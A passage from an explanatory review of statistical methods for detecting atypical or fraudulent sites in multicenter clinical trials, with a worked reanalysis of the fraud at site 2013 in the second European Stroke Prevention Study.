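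The basic version fails when a difference is extreme. If an event almost never happens at 48 sites and almost always happens at the other two, the model can fit these data only by treating both extremes as normal, so it flags nothing. This could easily happen in practice, for example when two sites never fill in a field that every other site completes. Desmet and colleagues added a correction that limits how far the fitted curve can rise at the far end. Niangoran (2024) later developed a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model. According to *A new centralized statistical monitoring method for detecting atypical distribution*, it performed about as well as the competing approach.

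### How a bad site hides itself

These models use data from all the sites to estimate what is normal, because nobody knows beforehand which sites to leave out. A bad site therefore distorts the standard used to judge it, an effect called masking.

Suppose that one of the ten sites in the example has a fault that adds 3 to every measurement. The fault raises the overall average by 3/10 = 0.3. On average, it also raises the estimated between-site variance by 3²/10 = 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, which raises the cutoff from 2.04 to 1.96 × √1.98 = 2.76. The faulty site's average should lie 3 above the others' true mean but only about 2.7 above the overall average, just below the new cutoff.

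Desmet and colleagues derived a formula for the chance of detection. Let *w* be the contamination, here the share of sites with the fault, and *s* the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of honest site averages. At the 5% level, the chance of detecting a large upward shift is approximately

$$\Phi\left((1-w)\,s - 1.96\sqrt{1+w(1-w)\,s^2}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the example, *s* is 3/1.04 = 2.9. If the statistician knew the true mean and variances of the honest sites, the chance of catching the faulty site would be 82%. With one faulty site in ten distorting the estimates, it falls to about 50%. With two faulty sites that share the same shift it is about 25%, and with three about 11%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not come from a real trial, but the simulation described below found a similar rate of 54% for one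 faulty site.

Masking also makes honest sites less likely to be flagged, because it raises the cutoff for every site. Masking is mainly a problem in small trials and in the early months of large ones, when few sites have data. In a trial with 100 sites, the same fault at one site would add only 0.09 to the estimated variance. With five or fewer equally large sites, the model in its usual form can't flag any site at the 5% level, however extreme its data, because the outlier makes up too much of the estimated variance.

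The same happens with yes-or-no variables. When Desmet and colleagues increased the number of atypical sites in their example from two to 20 out of 50, the upper cutoff rose from 27 events to 39. A site with the faulty probability of 60% would have 30 events on average, so it would usually pass. They designed the test for trials in which at most about 5% of sites are atypical, and very often only one site is.

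### Robust estimates and mixtures

One remedy is to estimate the standard with statistics that extreme sites barely affect, such as the median in place of the mean and the median distance from it in place of the standard deviation. Desmet and colleagues (2014) compared their standard method with two robust versions on simulated data sets of 100 observations. The robust versions were far more sensitive when 30% of the data were contaminated. With 2% contamination, they were barely more sensitive and flagged many more honest observations, so the researchers kept the standard method.

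They also tried leaving each observation out of the data used to judge it, but this worked no better. That is unsurprising with 100 observations, because removing one hardly changes the estimates. The result may not apply to a trial with ten sites, where each site makes up a tenth of the data.

In *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials*, Hatayama and Yasui (2020) developed a different remedy for small trials. They assume that the patients' values come from three overlapping bell curves, one for normal sites and two that can fit values shifted up or down. They estimate each curve's average, spread and weight, and use the curve with the largest weight, the "body distribution", as the standard. A site is atypical if its average falls below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of what this curve predicts for a site of its size. About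 10% of honest sites should therefore fail by chance in each round of checks.

The researchers simulated a trial with ten sites and 48 patients, in which the sponsor checked the data three times and immediately corrected every site it flagged. In one scenario, the atypical sites all deviated in the same direction by different amounts. A method that fits a single curve to all the data had a 26% chance of catching one of these sites by the third check, while the mixture had a 73% chance. The two methods flagged honest sites about equally often.

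However, the mixture depends on an initial assumption that most of the data are sound. The main simulations assumed that the three weights were probably near 10%, 80% and 10%. When Hatayama and Yasui instead favored none of the three curves at the start, the method no longer worked well. They reply that nobody should run a trial in which good sites might be a minority. That is reasonable, but results that appear to come from the data still depend partly on this assumption.

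The more serious weakness is that the model separates honest sites from bad ones but assumes that all honest sites share one true average. The simulated honest sites also shared one true average, so the simulation could not reveal the problem.

### The distance statistic

A fourth method measures how far a site's patients are from the average of all patients in the trial. Pogue and colleagues had used the logarithm of this distance as one ingredient in models that predict fraud. Niangoran and colleagues turned it into a test by dividing it by the site's number of patients minus one:

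$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\frac{(y_{ij}-\bar{y})^2}{s^2}$$

Here ȳ and s² are the average and variance across all patients in the trial. The test compares D with the F distribution, which describes ratios of two variances, and flags the site if D is too large.

Suppose a site's patients have the usual variance of 4, but their average differs from the overall average by 2. Their mean squared distance from the overall average is then about 4 + 2² = 8. If the variance of all patients is 5, D is about 1.6. The cutoff for a site with 50 patients among 500 is about 1.4, so the distance test flags the site. But the site narrowly passes under the mixed-effects model, where the cutoff is 2.04.

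The distance test has no separate term for between-site variance, but s² includes it, so the test is more lenient than the t-test. D also rises when a site's patients are unusually spread out, so a large D does not prove that the site's average is wrong. Invented patients who cluster near the overall average produce a small D, which the test does not flag.

### Comparing the four methods

Niangoran and colleagues compared these methods on simulated trials, each repeated 1,000 times. In the basic version, ten sites had 50 patients each and one site was atypical. Honest sites averaged 10, so a 10% shift raised the atypical site's values by 1, or one standard deviation of the true differences between sites. The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of atypical sites a method flags, and specificity, the share of honest sites it does not flag.

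| Method | 10% shift | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 69% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 95% or more | never above 45% |
| Bayesian mixture | 61% | 73% | 87% | 97% | 95% or more | never above 45% |
| Distance | 24% | 52% | 83% | 97% | 95% or more | above 90% |
| Mixed-effects model | 7% | 26% | 54% | 81% | 95% or more | above 90% |

The t-test's specificity agrees with the calculation above, in which the test correctly passed 44% of honest sites. At a shift of 30% it almost always finds the bad site, but it also flags about five of the nine honest ones, so a sponsor that investigated every flag would visit most of the sites. The Bayesian mixture does no better because its model does not allow for the real differences between these honest sites. Niangoran and colleagues conclude that both methods' specificity is too low for practical use.

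The other two methods flag fewer than one honest site per trial on average. Their specificity approaches 100% as the shift grows because of masking, in which a very extreme site widens the range of values treated as normal. However, both methods miss most small shifts. At a 10% shift, the mixed-effects model flags the atypical site about as often as it would flag an honest one.

The distance test looks better than the mixed-effects model in the middle of the table, but much of the gap may come from where each method sets its cutoff. If the mixed-effects model flagged sites at the 20% level instead of the 5% level, it would have about an 82% chance of detecting a 30% shift, by the formula above, and would flag about 10% of honest sites. Both figures are close to the distance test's. A sponsor can therefore adjust the balance between detecting shifts and flagging honest sites by moving the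 cutoff, without changing the model.

Adding patients at each site improved the distance test's sensitivity more than the mixed-effects model's. For shifts of up to 30%, the model's sensitivity never exceeded 75% and hardly changed as sites grew, because between-site variance limits it. The distance test's sensitivity reached 90% with seven sites of 100 patients each, but its specificity falls as sites grow, because its cutoff moves closer to 1 while honest sites differ as much as before. By a rough calculation with the same variances, it would flag about one honest site in six if each site had 300 patients.

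Niangoran and colleagues also tested trials with two or three atypical sites instead of one, at a shift of 40%. Both methods then found the target site less often, as expected from masking. The mixed-effects model lost the most sensitivity in trials with few sites, and the distance test lost the most in trials with few sites or few patients per site.

The researchers argue that low sensitivity is acceptable because sponsors also monitor sites in other ways, while a false alarm creates real work. They suggest screening with a sensitive method and confirming with a specific one. Screening with the t-test and confirming with the mixed-effects model would probably help little, because almost any site that fails the mixed-effects model also fails the t-test. The pair would flag nearly the same sites as the mixed-effects model alone.

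Several features of the simulation limit what it can predict. The percentages depend on the chosen average of 10 and between-site standard deviation of 1, because a shift is easier to detect when it is large compared with the ordinary differences between sites. A 10% shift in body temperature, for example, would be almost four degrees, which any method would notice. The simulated data also came from the same kind of two-level model that the mixed-effects method assumes, with equal site sizes and bell-shaped data, which favored that method. Fronc and colleagues similarly note that researchers have tested some of the newer methods only on simulated data and should refine them on real trials.

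Desmet and colleagues tested their model under harsher conditions. Four of 200 simulated sites were atypical, two with averages shifted upward and two with averages shifted downward by the same amount. With a shift of three between-site standard deviations, the model found about 70% of the atypical sites. When site sizes varied and the atypical sites also had noisier data, it found only about half. A careless site could well have both shifted averages and noisier data.

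### Adjusting for countries and patients

Some of the variance between sites has known causes, such as the country or the type of hospital. Accounting for these causes reduces the remaining differences between honest sites, which makes real faults easier to find. The statistician can compare sites only with others of the same type or country, or add the known factors to the model as covariates and compare each site with the results predicted for its patients. Hatayama and Yasui recommend using covariates for differences in age, race and disease severity, provided that the statistician identifies these factors in advance.

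Adjustment can also reveal a problem that a raw comparison understates. In the German registry, one clinic had sicker patients than average but reported fewer adverse events. Fneish and colleagues picked it out for further investigation because the severity of its patients' illness made the low rate harder to explain. The clinic with the highest adverse event rate had reported reactions to COVID-19 vaccines as adverse events. That explanation came from reading the reports, and adjusting for patients' age or illness would not have revealed it.

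But an adjustment removes every difference associated with the factor, including those caused by faults. In the trial with the bad thermometers, comparing sites only within their own country would have meant comparing each of the 12 sites with the other 11, nearly all of which also had low readings. The fault would have become part of the "country effect", and the 12 sites would have looked normal. A sponsor can reduce this risk by also comparing whole countries, but this comparison is weaker because a trial has fewer countries than sites and the countries' populations really do differ.

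A site can also influence its own adjustment when its staff record the covariate. If doctors exaggerate how ill their patients are to qualify them for the trial, a model that adjusts for severity will predict worse results for that site. The adjustment may then hide unusual outcomes or make ordinary ones look unusual. Age and sex are safer covariates because staff have less room for judgment in recording them, although someone who invents patients can invent these too.

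The between-site variance can hide a fault in a similar way. The model treats this variance as honest, but estimates it from whatever the sites reported. If many sites measure blood pressure carelessly, each in its own way, their averages will scatter widely and the model will treat that scatter as normal. The same applies if several sites collude, which a later section discusses. Before relying on a test, a sponsor can compare the estimated variance with figures from earlier trials of the same measurement. An unusually large value is a reason to check how the sites take the measurement, even if the test flags none of them.

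## Combining hundreds of tests and choosing which sites to examine

A sponsor that runs every suitable test on every variable gets more results than anyone can read. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) ran 838 tests on each of the 60 sites in the second European Stroke Prevention Study, producing 50,280 p-values. Even if every test correctly allows for legitimate differences between sites, chance alone should put about 2,500 p-values below 0.05, or about 42 per site. The sponsor has to decide from each site's 838 results whether to examine that site.

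One way to combine the test results is the data inconsistency score, which the Belgian company CluePoints computes in the monitoring software it sells. CluePoints staff took part in all the studies of the score described below.

### From a table of p-values to one score

The calculation starts with a table with a row for each site and a column for each test. In the stroke trial, 337 columns concerned missing values and numbers of records, and 319 concerned categorical variables, such as whether a patient had a certain symptom. Only 167, a fifth of the total, concerned continuous measurements such as blood pressure, and two tested correlations.

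The software then removes columns that would only add noise. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2015) describe an early version of the rules in a patent application, *Method for Central Statistical Monitoring of Data*, whose first claim covers data from outside medicine. These rules drop a test if, for example, more than 30% of sites have no result, no site's p-value is small enough to survive a correction for multiple comparisons, or more than 10% of sites have p-values below 0.01. A test with that many low p-values may not suit the variable, but dropping it also discards evidence of any real fault shared by more than a tenth of the sites.

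Next, each test receives a weight, with lower weights for tests that are highly correlated with others. Suppose a site's blood pressure cuff reads too low, and the test of average blood pressure at each of ten visits gives a p-value of 0.001. All ten results reflect the same fault, so giving each a weight of 0.1 makes them count as one test in total.

The software then takes the weighted geometric mean of the site's p-values, which is an average on a logarithmic scale:

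$$G_i = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Here *p* is site *i*'s p-value on test *j*, and *w* is the test's weight. The logarithm makes small p-values count for more than they would in an ordinary average. For example, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 0.005 is about 0.25, while their geometric mean is 0.05. If the site with the faulty cuff also has ten unrelated tests with p-values of 0.37, its geometric mean is 0.02 without the weights and 0.22 with them.

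The geometric mean is not itself a p-value, so the software uses resampling to estimate the probability P that an ordinary site would have a geometric mean at least as low. The data inconsistency score is

$$\mathrm{DIS}_i = -\log_{10} P_i$$

A P-value of 0.05 gives a score of 1.3, the usual threshold, and each additional point means the result is ten times less likely to occur by chance.

In their review, Fronc and colleagues give a simpler formula that stops at the geometric mean of the p-values, and they call the result the data inconsistency score. They acknowledge that the real calculation is more complicated, but their formula would not work with the threshold of 1.3. A geometric mean of p-values lies between 0 and 1, so no site could reach the threshold, and the most suspicious sites would have the lowest scores. They also describe the weights as proportional to the correlation between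 tests, which, taken literally, would give overlapping tests more weight instead of less.

### Why the average needs resampling

If a site is ordinary and a test is accurate, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln *p* has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The average of −ln *p* over *k* independent, equally weighted tests also has a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√k. The geometric mean of an ordinary site's p-values is therefore near e⁻¹, or 0.37.

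With 838 independent tests, the standard deviation would be only 0.035. A site whose average is 1.1 would then be 2.9 standard deviations too high, even though its geometric mean of 0.33 is close to 0.37. About one ordinary site in 400 would have an average at least that high, so the site's score would be about 2.6.

However, tests on the same patients are not independent. If each pair of −ln *p* values has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average becomes

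$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

If the correlation ρ between tests is only 0.02, the standard deviation of a site's average rises from 0.035 to 0.146. About one ordinary site in four would then have an average of at least 1.1, and a site with an average of 1.1 would score about 0.6. A sponsor that assumed the tests were independent would flag many sites that had done nothing unusual.

The real correlations between tests differ from pair to pair, and no simple formula covers them all, but resampling avoids the need for one. The computer repeatedly uses the trial's own data to generate results for a hypothetical ordinary site, computes their geometric mean each time, and counts how often it is at least as low as the real site's. This works only if the generated results preserve the correlations between the tests.

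Even after correcting for correlation between tests, a high score can have an innocent cause. Older patients have more illnesses, take more drugs and have more abnormal laboratory results, so a site that enrolls them can be atypical on dozens of tests at once. In the stroke trial, the highest score, 5.0, belonged to a site with older patients, not to the site that had committed fraud.

### How a few extreme results disappear

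An average over hundreds of tests can hide a severe fault that affects only a few of them. Suppose that five of a site's 838 tests have p-values of one in ten million and that the other 833 are ordinary. Chance alone would produce even one result that extreme in only about one of 200 trials of this size. Each of the five has a −ln *p* of 16.1, so the site's average is

$$\frac{833 \times 1 + 5 \times 16.1}{838} = 1.09$$

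With the correlation of 0.02, this is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The site's score is about 0.6, far below the threshold of 1.3. A site exactly at the mean would score 0.3. If the tests were independent, the score would be about 2.2 and the site would be flagged.

Suppose instead that 100 of the tests have p-values of 0.01 and the rest are ordinary. None of these results would stand out, because chance produces about 500 p-values of 0.01 or less in a trial this large. But the average rises to 1.43 and the score exceeds 2. The score is therefore good at finding a site that is slightly odd in many ways, such as one that invents whole patients, but poor at finding one that is very odd in a few.

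Dilution also means that testing many irrelevant variables can hide a bad site. If the sponsor had run only 200 tests, including the five extreme ones, the site would have scored about 2 at the same correlation.

In the early version of the score, Buyse and colleagues partly remedied this by averaging only a chosen share of each site's p-values, taking the smallest ones. If that share is a tenth, the average for an ordinary site is about 3.3, and the five extreme results raise it by 0.8 instead of 0.09. Honest sites' averages also vary more because they depend on fewer results, but detection still improves overall if the tests are independent. Buyse and colleagues also computed separate scores for five kinds of test, including tests of dates and of digits, so that the most numerous kind would not dominate the others. However, they replaced every p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰. This prevents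 a single result from dominating, but it also means that one test out of 838 can never raise the full average by more than 0.03.

The other remedy is to look at the extreme p-values directly and flag a site if any of them is too small to be due to chance, given the number of tests.

*A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data* (van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues, 2017) avoids the averaging. Its procedure runs only seven analyses on data from before treatment, chosen to detect features that fabricated data should have. Each analysis flags about a tenth of the sites, and a site with three or more flags needs investigation. If the analyses were independent, 2.6% of honest sites would reach three flags by chance. The rule is easy to understand and can be computed without special software. But it ignores how extreme each result is, so it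 can select a site with mildly unusual results on three analyses and miss one with wildly implausible results on two.

### Testing the score on a contaminated trial

*Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues, 2019) tested the score on real data with known faults. The data came from a Japanese trial of treatments for stomach cancer, with 1,495 patients at 232 hospitals, in which an earlier check had found no serious problems. Researchers at the University of Tokyo altered the data by computer, varying the share of sites affected, the share of patients whose data were changed at each site, and the number and type of variables changed. A team at CluePoints then ran the software without knowing which sites had been altered.

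The team compared three ways of flagging a site: by extreme individual p-values (corrected for the number of tests), by the data inconsistency score, and by both together. Each flagged fewer than 7% of the unaltered sites in every scenario. Using both together generally found slightly more of the altered sites but raised slightly more false alarms.

Even a method with 93% specificity can flag more good sites than bad ones, because most trials contain few bad sites. In a trial with 100 sites, two of them bad, a method that catches both and passes 93% of the good sites will flag about nine sites, seven of them wrongly.

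The chance of finding an altered site depended heavily on the type of fault. Trotta (2020), in *Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management*, reports that no rule had any power to detect changes to a single categorical variable, however many patients or sites were affected. The rules did detect changes to a single continuous variable if they affected most patients at one site, especially if staff had measured it repeatedly. All three rules worked best when few sites were bad but many of their patients and variables were affected. Trotta finds this somewhat reassuring, because a site that fabricates on a large scale fits that description. The rules could miss small faults at small sites, and most sites in the Japanese trial were small, with an average of about six patients.

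The blinding makes these results more credible than most vendors' tests of their own products. But the faults were computer-generated, and a person trying to avoid detection might choose ones that are harder to find. The trial data were also clean before the faults were added. In an ordinary trial, many honest mistakes would widen the differences between sites and make any one fault harder to see.

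The most important limit is how much contamination the method can handle. De Viron and colleagues cite work by Trotta and colleagues showing that it may miss atypical data once they make up more than about 20% of the total. Their examples are a shared misunderstanding of the protocol and equipment that is miscalibrated everywhere. The cause is masking, which weakens every test that the fault affects, and averaging the p-values afterward cannot restore their lost power.

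The 20% is a share of the data, so one very large site could reach it alone. De Viron and colleagues advise using the method only in trials with at least five sites, but this minimum looks too low. With five sites of equal size, one bad site supplies 20% of the data, and the usual mixed-effects model cannot flag any site at the 5% level.

### Measures chosen in advance

Many sponsors instead decide beforehand what to monitor. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2022), in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, studied nine commonly used key risk indicators across 212 trials. With only nine results per site, the ordinary results do little to dilute an unusual one, and a monitor who sees a low adverse event rate immediately knows what to ask the site about.

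Indicators can also use information that is not in the patients' data. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* (Valdés-Márquez, Hopewell and colleagues, 2011) describes indicators developed for a trial with more than 25,000 patients. One measured how long staff kept the electronic form open during a visit, since an implausibly short visit suggests that they skipped part of it. Tests of the recorded blood pressures would not reveal this. The researchers gave each site a yes-or-no score on every indicator, then combined the scores with weights that depended on the kind of problem they were looking for, because fabrication and honest breaches of protocol have different signs.

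The main argument against indicators is that they find only the problems someone expected. In their patent application, Buyse and colleagues add that each new trial needs its own programming and that some of the data go unused. Valdés-Márquez and colleagues agree that their own approach must be tailored to each trial. The inventors had a competing product to promote, but a sponsor that relies on indicators alone does leave hundreds of variables unchecked.

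An indicator becomes a trigger when crossing a fixed limit automatically leads to a visit or some other action. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, suggest thinking of such methods as estimates of the risk of "not going to site now". Fixed triggers are easy to explain, and sites can know in advance what will lead to a visit. They also still work when many sites share a fault, because the limit does not move with the average across sites. However, a limit that ignores site size will often select the wrong sites.

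Valdés-Márquez and colleagues flagged sites whose rate of serious adverse events was below half the median across sites, a cutoff they call arbitrary. If the median is 10%, an honest site with ten patients has a 35% chance of recording no events and being flagged. A site with 500 patients and a rate of 6% would not be flagged, although only about one in a thousand honest sites of that size would have a rate that low by chance.

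A funnel plot deals with size by showing each site's rate against its number of patients *n*, with limits that narrow as sites grow. For a yes-or-no event with an overall rate μ, the usual 95% limits are

$$\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

With μ at 10%, the limits for 500 patients are 7.4% and 12.6%, so the large site with a rate of 6% now falls outside them, while a site with ten patients and no events does not. Anyone can see from the plot which sites are unusual and how much data supports the suspicion. But these limits assume that honest sites differ only by chance. If the parameter ρ from the beta-binomial model is 0.02, the limits for 500 patients widen to 1.3% and 18.7%, and the large site is no longer unusual. A funnel plot shows only one measure, so a sponsor that draws hundreds of them still has to combine the results to choose which sites to examine.

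Quality tolerance limits apply to the whole trial. The ICH guideline introduced them in 2016. Under the guideline, sponsors should evaluate any breach and summarize important breaches in the final study report, as Wolfs, Bojarski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quality Tolerance Limits’ Place in the Quality Management System*. *Risk-Based Quality Management* recommends setting two or three limits, for example on the share of patients lost to follow-up or assigned to the wrong treatment group.

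Quality tolerance limits can reveal faults that comparisons between sites miss. If 20% of patients drop out at every site, no site is atypical, but the trial has breached a limit of 10%. Setting a limit is difficult because sponsors must do it before the trial has any data. *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials* offers figures from past trials as a guide, and *An Overview of Current Statistical Methods for Implementing Quality Tolerance Limits* recommends adding earlier warning signals so that sponsors can try to prevent a breach. Sponsors adopted the limits slowly, perhaps partly because they feared that reporting a breach would endanger the approval of their drug. In a 2020 survey that *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* reports, 11% of all trials and 27% of newly started ones had them.

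These approaches can be used together, and the case for doing so is strong because they miss different problems. There is less evidence on how well any of them works. Cragg and colleagues found 30 reports of methods for choosing sites, of which 20 described central statistical monitoring and nine described triggers. Although 21 assessed effectiveness in some way, most of those gave little information about whether the flagged concerns were meaningful problems. None gave detailed costs for building and maintaining the central checks, so the reports don't show whether a more elaborate method is worth its cost.

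### How many false alarms to accept

The threshold of 1.3 corrects for the number of tests at a site but not for the number of sites. In a trial with 60 honest sites, about three should exceed it by chance, and there is a 95% probability that at least one will. A strict correction for 60 comparisons would raise the threshold to 3.1.

De Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024) defend the lower threshold in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, arguing that flagging too many sites is safer than flagging too few. They are right to some extent. Someone on the study team usually starts by reading the flagged site's results, and the team can dismiss a false alarm without contacting the site, whereas missing a bad site may spoil the data of hundreds of patients. The score also ranks the sites, so a team with little time can start at the top. But the argument weakens as trials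 grow. With 300 honest sites, about 15 will exceed the threshold by chance, and a team that has dismissed a dozen false alarms may not read the next one carefully.

Analysts can choose a stricter threshold, which reduces the flags due to chance but not those due to innocent differences between sites. CluePoints used a threshold of 3 instead of 1.3 on the unaltered data from the Japanese stomach cancer trial. Among the 168 sites analyzed, about 0.17 of a site should exceed 3 by chance. Three sites exceeded it, so about 6% of the flags were expected to be due to chance. None of the three had a serious problem. One opened on Saturdays, and the other two had only two patients each.

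Sponsors also repeat the analysis while the trial runs, often every month, and each look gives an honest site another chance to exceed the threshold. Because each look includes all the earlier data, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly looks is lower than the 46% it would be if the looks were independent. For a single two-sided test at the 5% level on steadily accumulating data, the chance is about 8% after two looks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. It is probably lower for the score, since an honest site's deviation comes partly from its patients and routines, which hardly change from month to month, but over a long trial noticeably more than three of 60 honest sites will probably be flagged at some point.

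De Viron and colleagues saw such changes when they reran the stroke trial's analysis on earlier versions of its database. Three of the five sites flagged at the end had scores below 2, and these three were not above the threshold in every version. Two other sites exceeded it only in some of the earlier versions. A sponsor can wait for a second analysis before acting on a marginal score, but successive analyses share most of their data, so a second flag a month later adds little new evidence.

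Recording which values the sites have already checked can also limit repeated alarms. *Flexible outlier detection in multicenter clinical trials* (Rigdon, Saldana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches every relevant variable for extreme values. Its first step treats a value as a potential outlier only if the site has not already verified it. This saves staff from answering the same question every month, but it also lets a site remove a false value from the list by confirming it.

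## Whether the method finds known fraud

Statisticians can test a fraud detector only on trials where the fraudulent sites are already known, and sponsors seldom publish such cases. Of the 30 reports Cragg and colleagues reviewed, only three tried a method on a real trial with fabricated data. In one of those, an audit had determined whether fraud occurred at only 2 of the 17 sites. Other researchers have instead planted invented records in honest trials. The best-documented real case comes from the second European Stroke Prevention Study.

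### Site 2013 in the stroke trial

The trial ran from February 1989 to March 1995 and enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 sites in 13 countries. All had recently had a stroke or a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. They received aspirin, dipyridamole (another drug that hinders clotting), both or neither, with placebos to conceal the assignment. Site 2013 enrolled 438 patients, almost four times the average. Its investigator was a neurologist in the Dutch town of Almelo. *Fraude door Almelose neuroloog nader toegelicht* (Meijer van Putten, 1998) covers the case.

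According to their own account, which Venet and colleagues quote, the organizers considered fraud a possibility early in recruitment. Intensive monitoring could not prove it "one way or the other", and the external audit "also failed to establish guilt or innocence". One likely reason is that most of the 438 patients, though they never received the trial medication, were real people with cerebrovascular disease. An auditor who looked for a patient's chart would have found it, with a genuine diagnosis.

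De Viron and colleagues report that the study team made a detailed statistical assessment of the site's data in June 1992, and that a for-cause audit followed in January 1993 and a review of blood samples in June 1993. The statistical assessment found very few adverse events, and very little variation in blood pressure or in the number of unused capsules that patients returned for staff to count. Real patients forget different numbers of doses, so these counts should vary.

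The site's blood samples provided the decisive evidence. Their drug concentrations had a very different distribution from those at other sites, and the prescribed doses could not have produced them. A later test of plasma proteins indicated that every sample from the site was a mixture of blood from a few individuals. The organizers excluded the site, and a court convicted the investigator after long proceedings.

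Excluding the site did not materially change the trial's results. The site had supplied 6% of the patients, so if none of them took the drugs, including them would have shrunk any true treatment effect by roughly 6%. Including them could not have created a false effect, because the fraud affected all treatment groups equally.

### The blinded reanalysis

In August 2020, a team using the CluePoints software received the database. The team knew that the trial contained fraud but not where it was or what form it took. They ran 838 tests on each of the 60 sites, and five sites had a data inconsistency score above the threshold of 1.3.

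| Site | Patients | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more illnesses, more severe bleeding, more abnormal examinations |
| B (site 2013) | 438 | 4.14 | Few adverse events, low variation, many missing values |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Odd vital signs and laboratory results, including repeated values; two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More disability at entry, many complaints, low rate of correct drug use |
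| E | 143 | 1.46 | More illnesses and other medicines at entry; 72 patients dropped out |

Site 2013 had reported no minor adverse events and too few serious ones. None of its 438 stroke patients had a recorded bleeding or vascular event, which is remarkable in a trial of drugs that hinder clotting. Pulse, systolic pressure and many laboratory results hardly varied between patients or from visit to visit. The study team had made no statistical finding on the laboratory results in the 1990s. Mixing blood from a few people would explain why those results were so uniform.

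Site 2013 had many missing values, contrary to the rule of thumb that fabricated records have too few. A check only for overly complete records would not have flagged it.

De Viron and colleagues attribute site A's top rank to its older, sicker patients. The explanation is convincing because the site's unusual results fit together medically and are the opposite of the pattern at site 2013, where the data show almost nothing happening to any patient. However, the researchers inferred this explanation from the database and do not report checking it against the site's charts.

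The other three sites are harder to judge. Their scores are barely above the threshold, and chance alone should put about three of 60 honest sites above it. De Viron and colleagues write only that these sites would have deserved closer scrutiny in a running trial. Of the five sites the reanalysis flagged, one had proven fraud, one was probably innocent, and three remain unresolved.

The blinding was also weaker than it sounds. Venet and colleagues had stated in 2012 that the excluded site had 438 patients, and Buyse was an author of both papers, so anyone who knew the earlier paper could have identified the site by its number of patients. This could hardly have changed the scores, because the software runs the same tests on every site, but it could have influenced how people interpreted the scores.

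### How much earlier the warning would have come

De Viron and colleagues then cut the database back to earlier and earlier dates to see when site 2013 would first have exceeded the threshold.

| Data up to | Share of the site's data | Patients enrolled there | Score | Rank among the 60 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | 20% | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
| May 1991 | 25% | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| September 1991 | 30% | 241 | 1.83 | 3 |
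| February 1992 | 50% | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
| December 1992 | 75% | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |
| End of trial | 100% | 438 | 4.14 | 2 |

The site first exceeds the threshold in May 1991, 13 months before the study team's statistical assessment. CluePoints claims on its website that its software would have flagged the data at least a year before the traditional approach did.

That comparison favors the software too much. The team analyzed the data in June 1992 but, by its own account, had become suspicious early in recruitment. In May 1991, site 2013 ranked only fourth, with a score of 1.73, so a sponsor would have had three more unusual-looking sites to examine first, at least one of them innocent. With the stricter threshold of 3, which CluePoints used on the Japanese stomach cancer trial, the software would have flagged the site at some point between February and December 1992, which is about when the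 team found the problem without it.

The team then needed a year after its statistical assessment to find proof. If an investigation that began in May 1991 had taken as long, it would have ended in May 1992, when the site had already enrolled at least 284 patients. The earlier warning would therefore have prevented at most about 150 of the 438 enrollments. It would still have been useful, because a computer could have produced it without anyone first suspecting the site.

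The dates are also based on better data than the sponsor had at the time. De Viron and colleagues used the final database, from which data managers had removed ordinary errors, and they acknowledge that this may have made detection easier. They also divided the data by visit date, although the forms would have taken time to reach the sponsor.

### A simpler procedure on the same trial

Van den Bor and colleagues found the same site, site 2013, using only data from before treatment. Their seven analyses flagged it in most of the repeated runs on accumulating data. Cragg and colleagues report that the median share of false positives stayed below 10% in every scenario. With the best settings, the procedure caught the site every time and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other sites.

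Data from before treatment were enough for the procedure to catch the site. This is a little surprising, because most of the patients were real and their measurements at entry could have been genuine. The result suggests that someone had invented or copied many of these measurements too.

This result suggests that people other than the software's vendor can make the method work. But both studies found the same site in the same trial, so the result doesn't add a second case. The best settings were also judged by how well they detected a site already known to be fraudulent. Van den Bor and colleagues call for tests on independent trials with known fabrication.

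### Risk scores learned from nine fraudulent sites

The cardiovascular trial POISE supplied more cases, with documented fabrication at 9 of 109 sites. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, used these sites to learn what fraudulent data look like. The software used by de Viron and colleagues instead flags anything unusual and needs no examples of fraud.

The researchers started with 52 possible warning signs from earlier publications and reduced them to 18 that overlapped little. They used these to build five risk scores, each of which gives a site points for the signs it shows. A randomly chosen fraudulent site had a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 of scoring higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Three of the scores could catch at least eight of the nine fraudulent sites (more than 80%) while passing more than 80% of the honest ones.

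These figures are probably too high, because the researchers built and tested the scores on the same nine sites. If all 52 signs were worthless, two or three would still differ between the fraudulent and honest sites at the 5% level by chance. A score built from those signs would look accurate in POISE but fail in other trials.

Pogue and colleagues tested the scores for false alarms by applying them to HOPE, a second trial, in which nobody had found any fabrication. According to Cragg and colleagues, one score flagged only 2 of HOPE's 180 larger sites, which is an excellent result. But a trial without fraud can't show whether the scores catch fraud, and Pogue and colleagues state that the scores still need testing on another trial that contains fraud. They also want tests outside cardiovascular medicine.

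### Fakes planted by researchers

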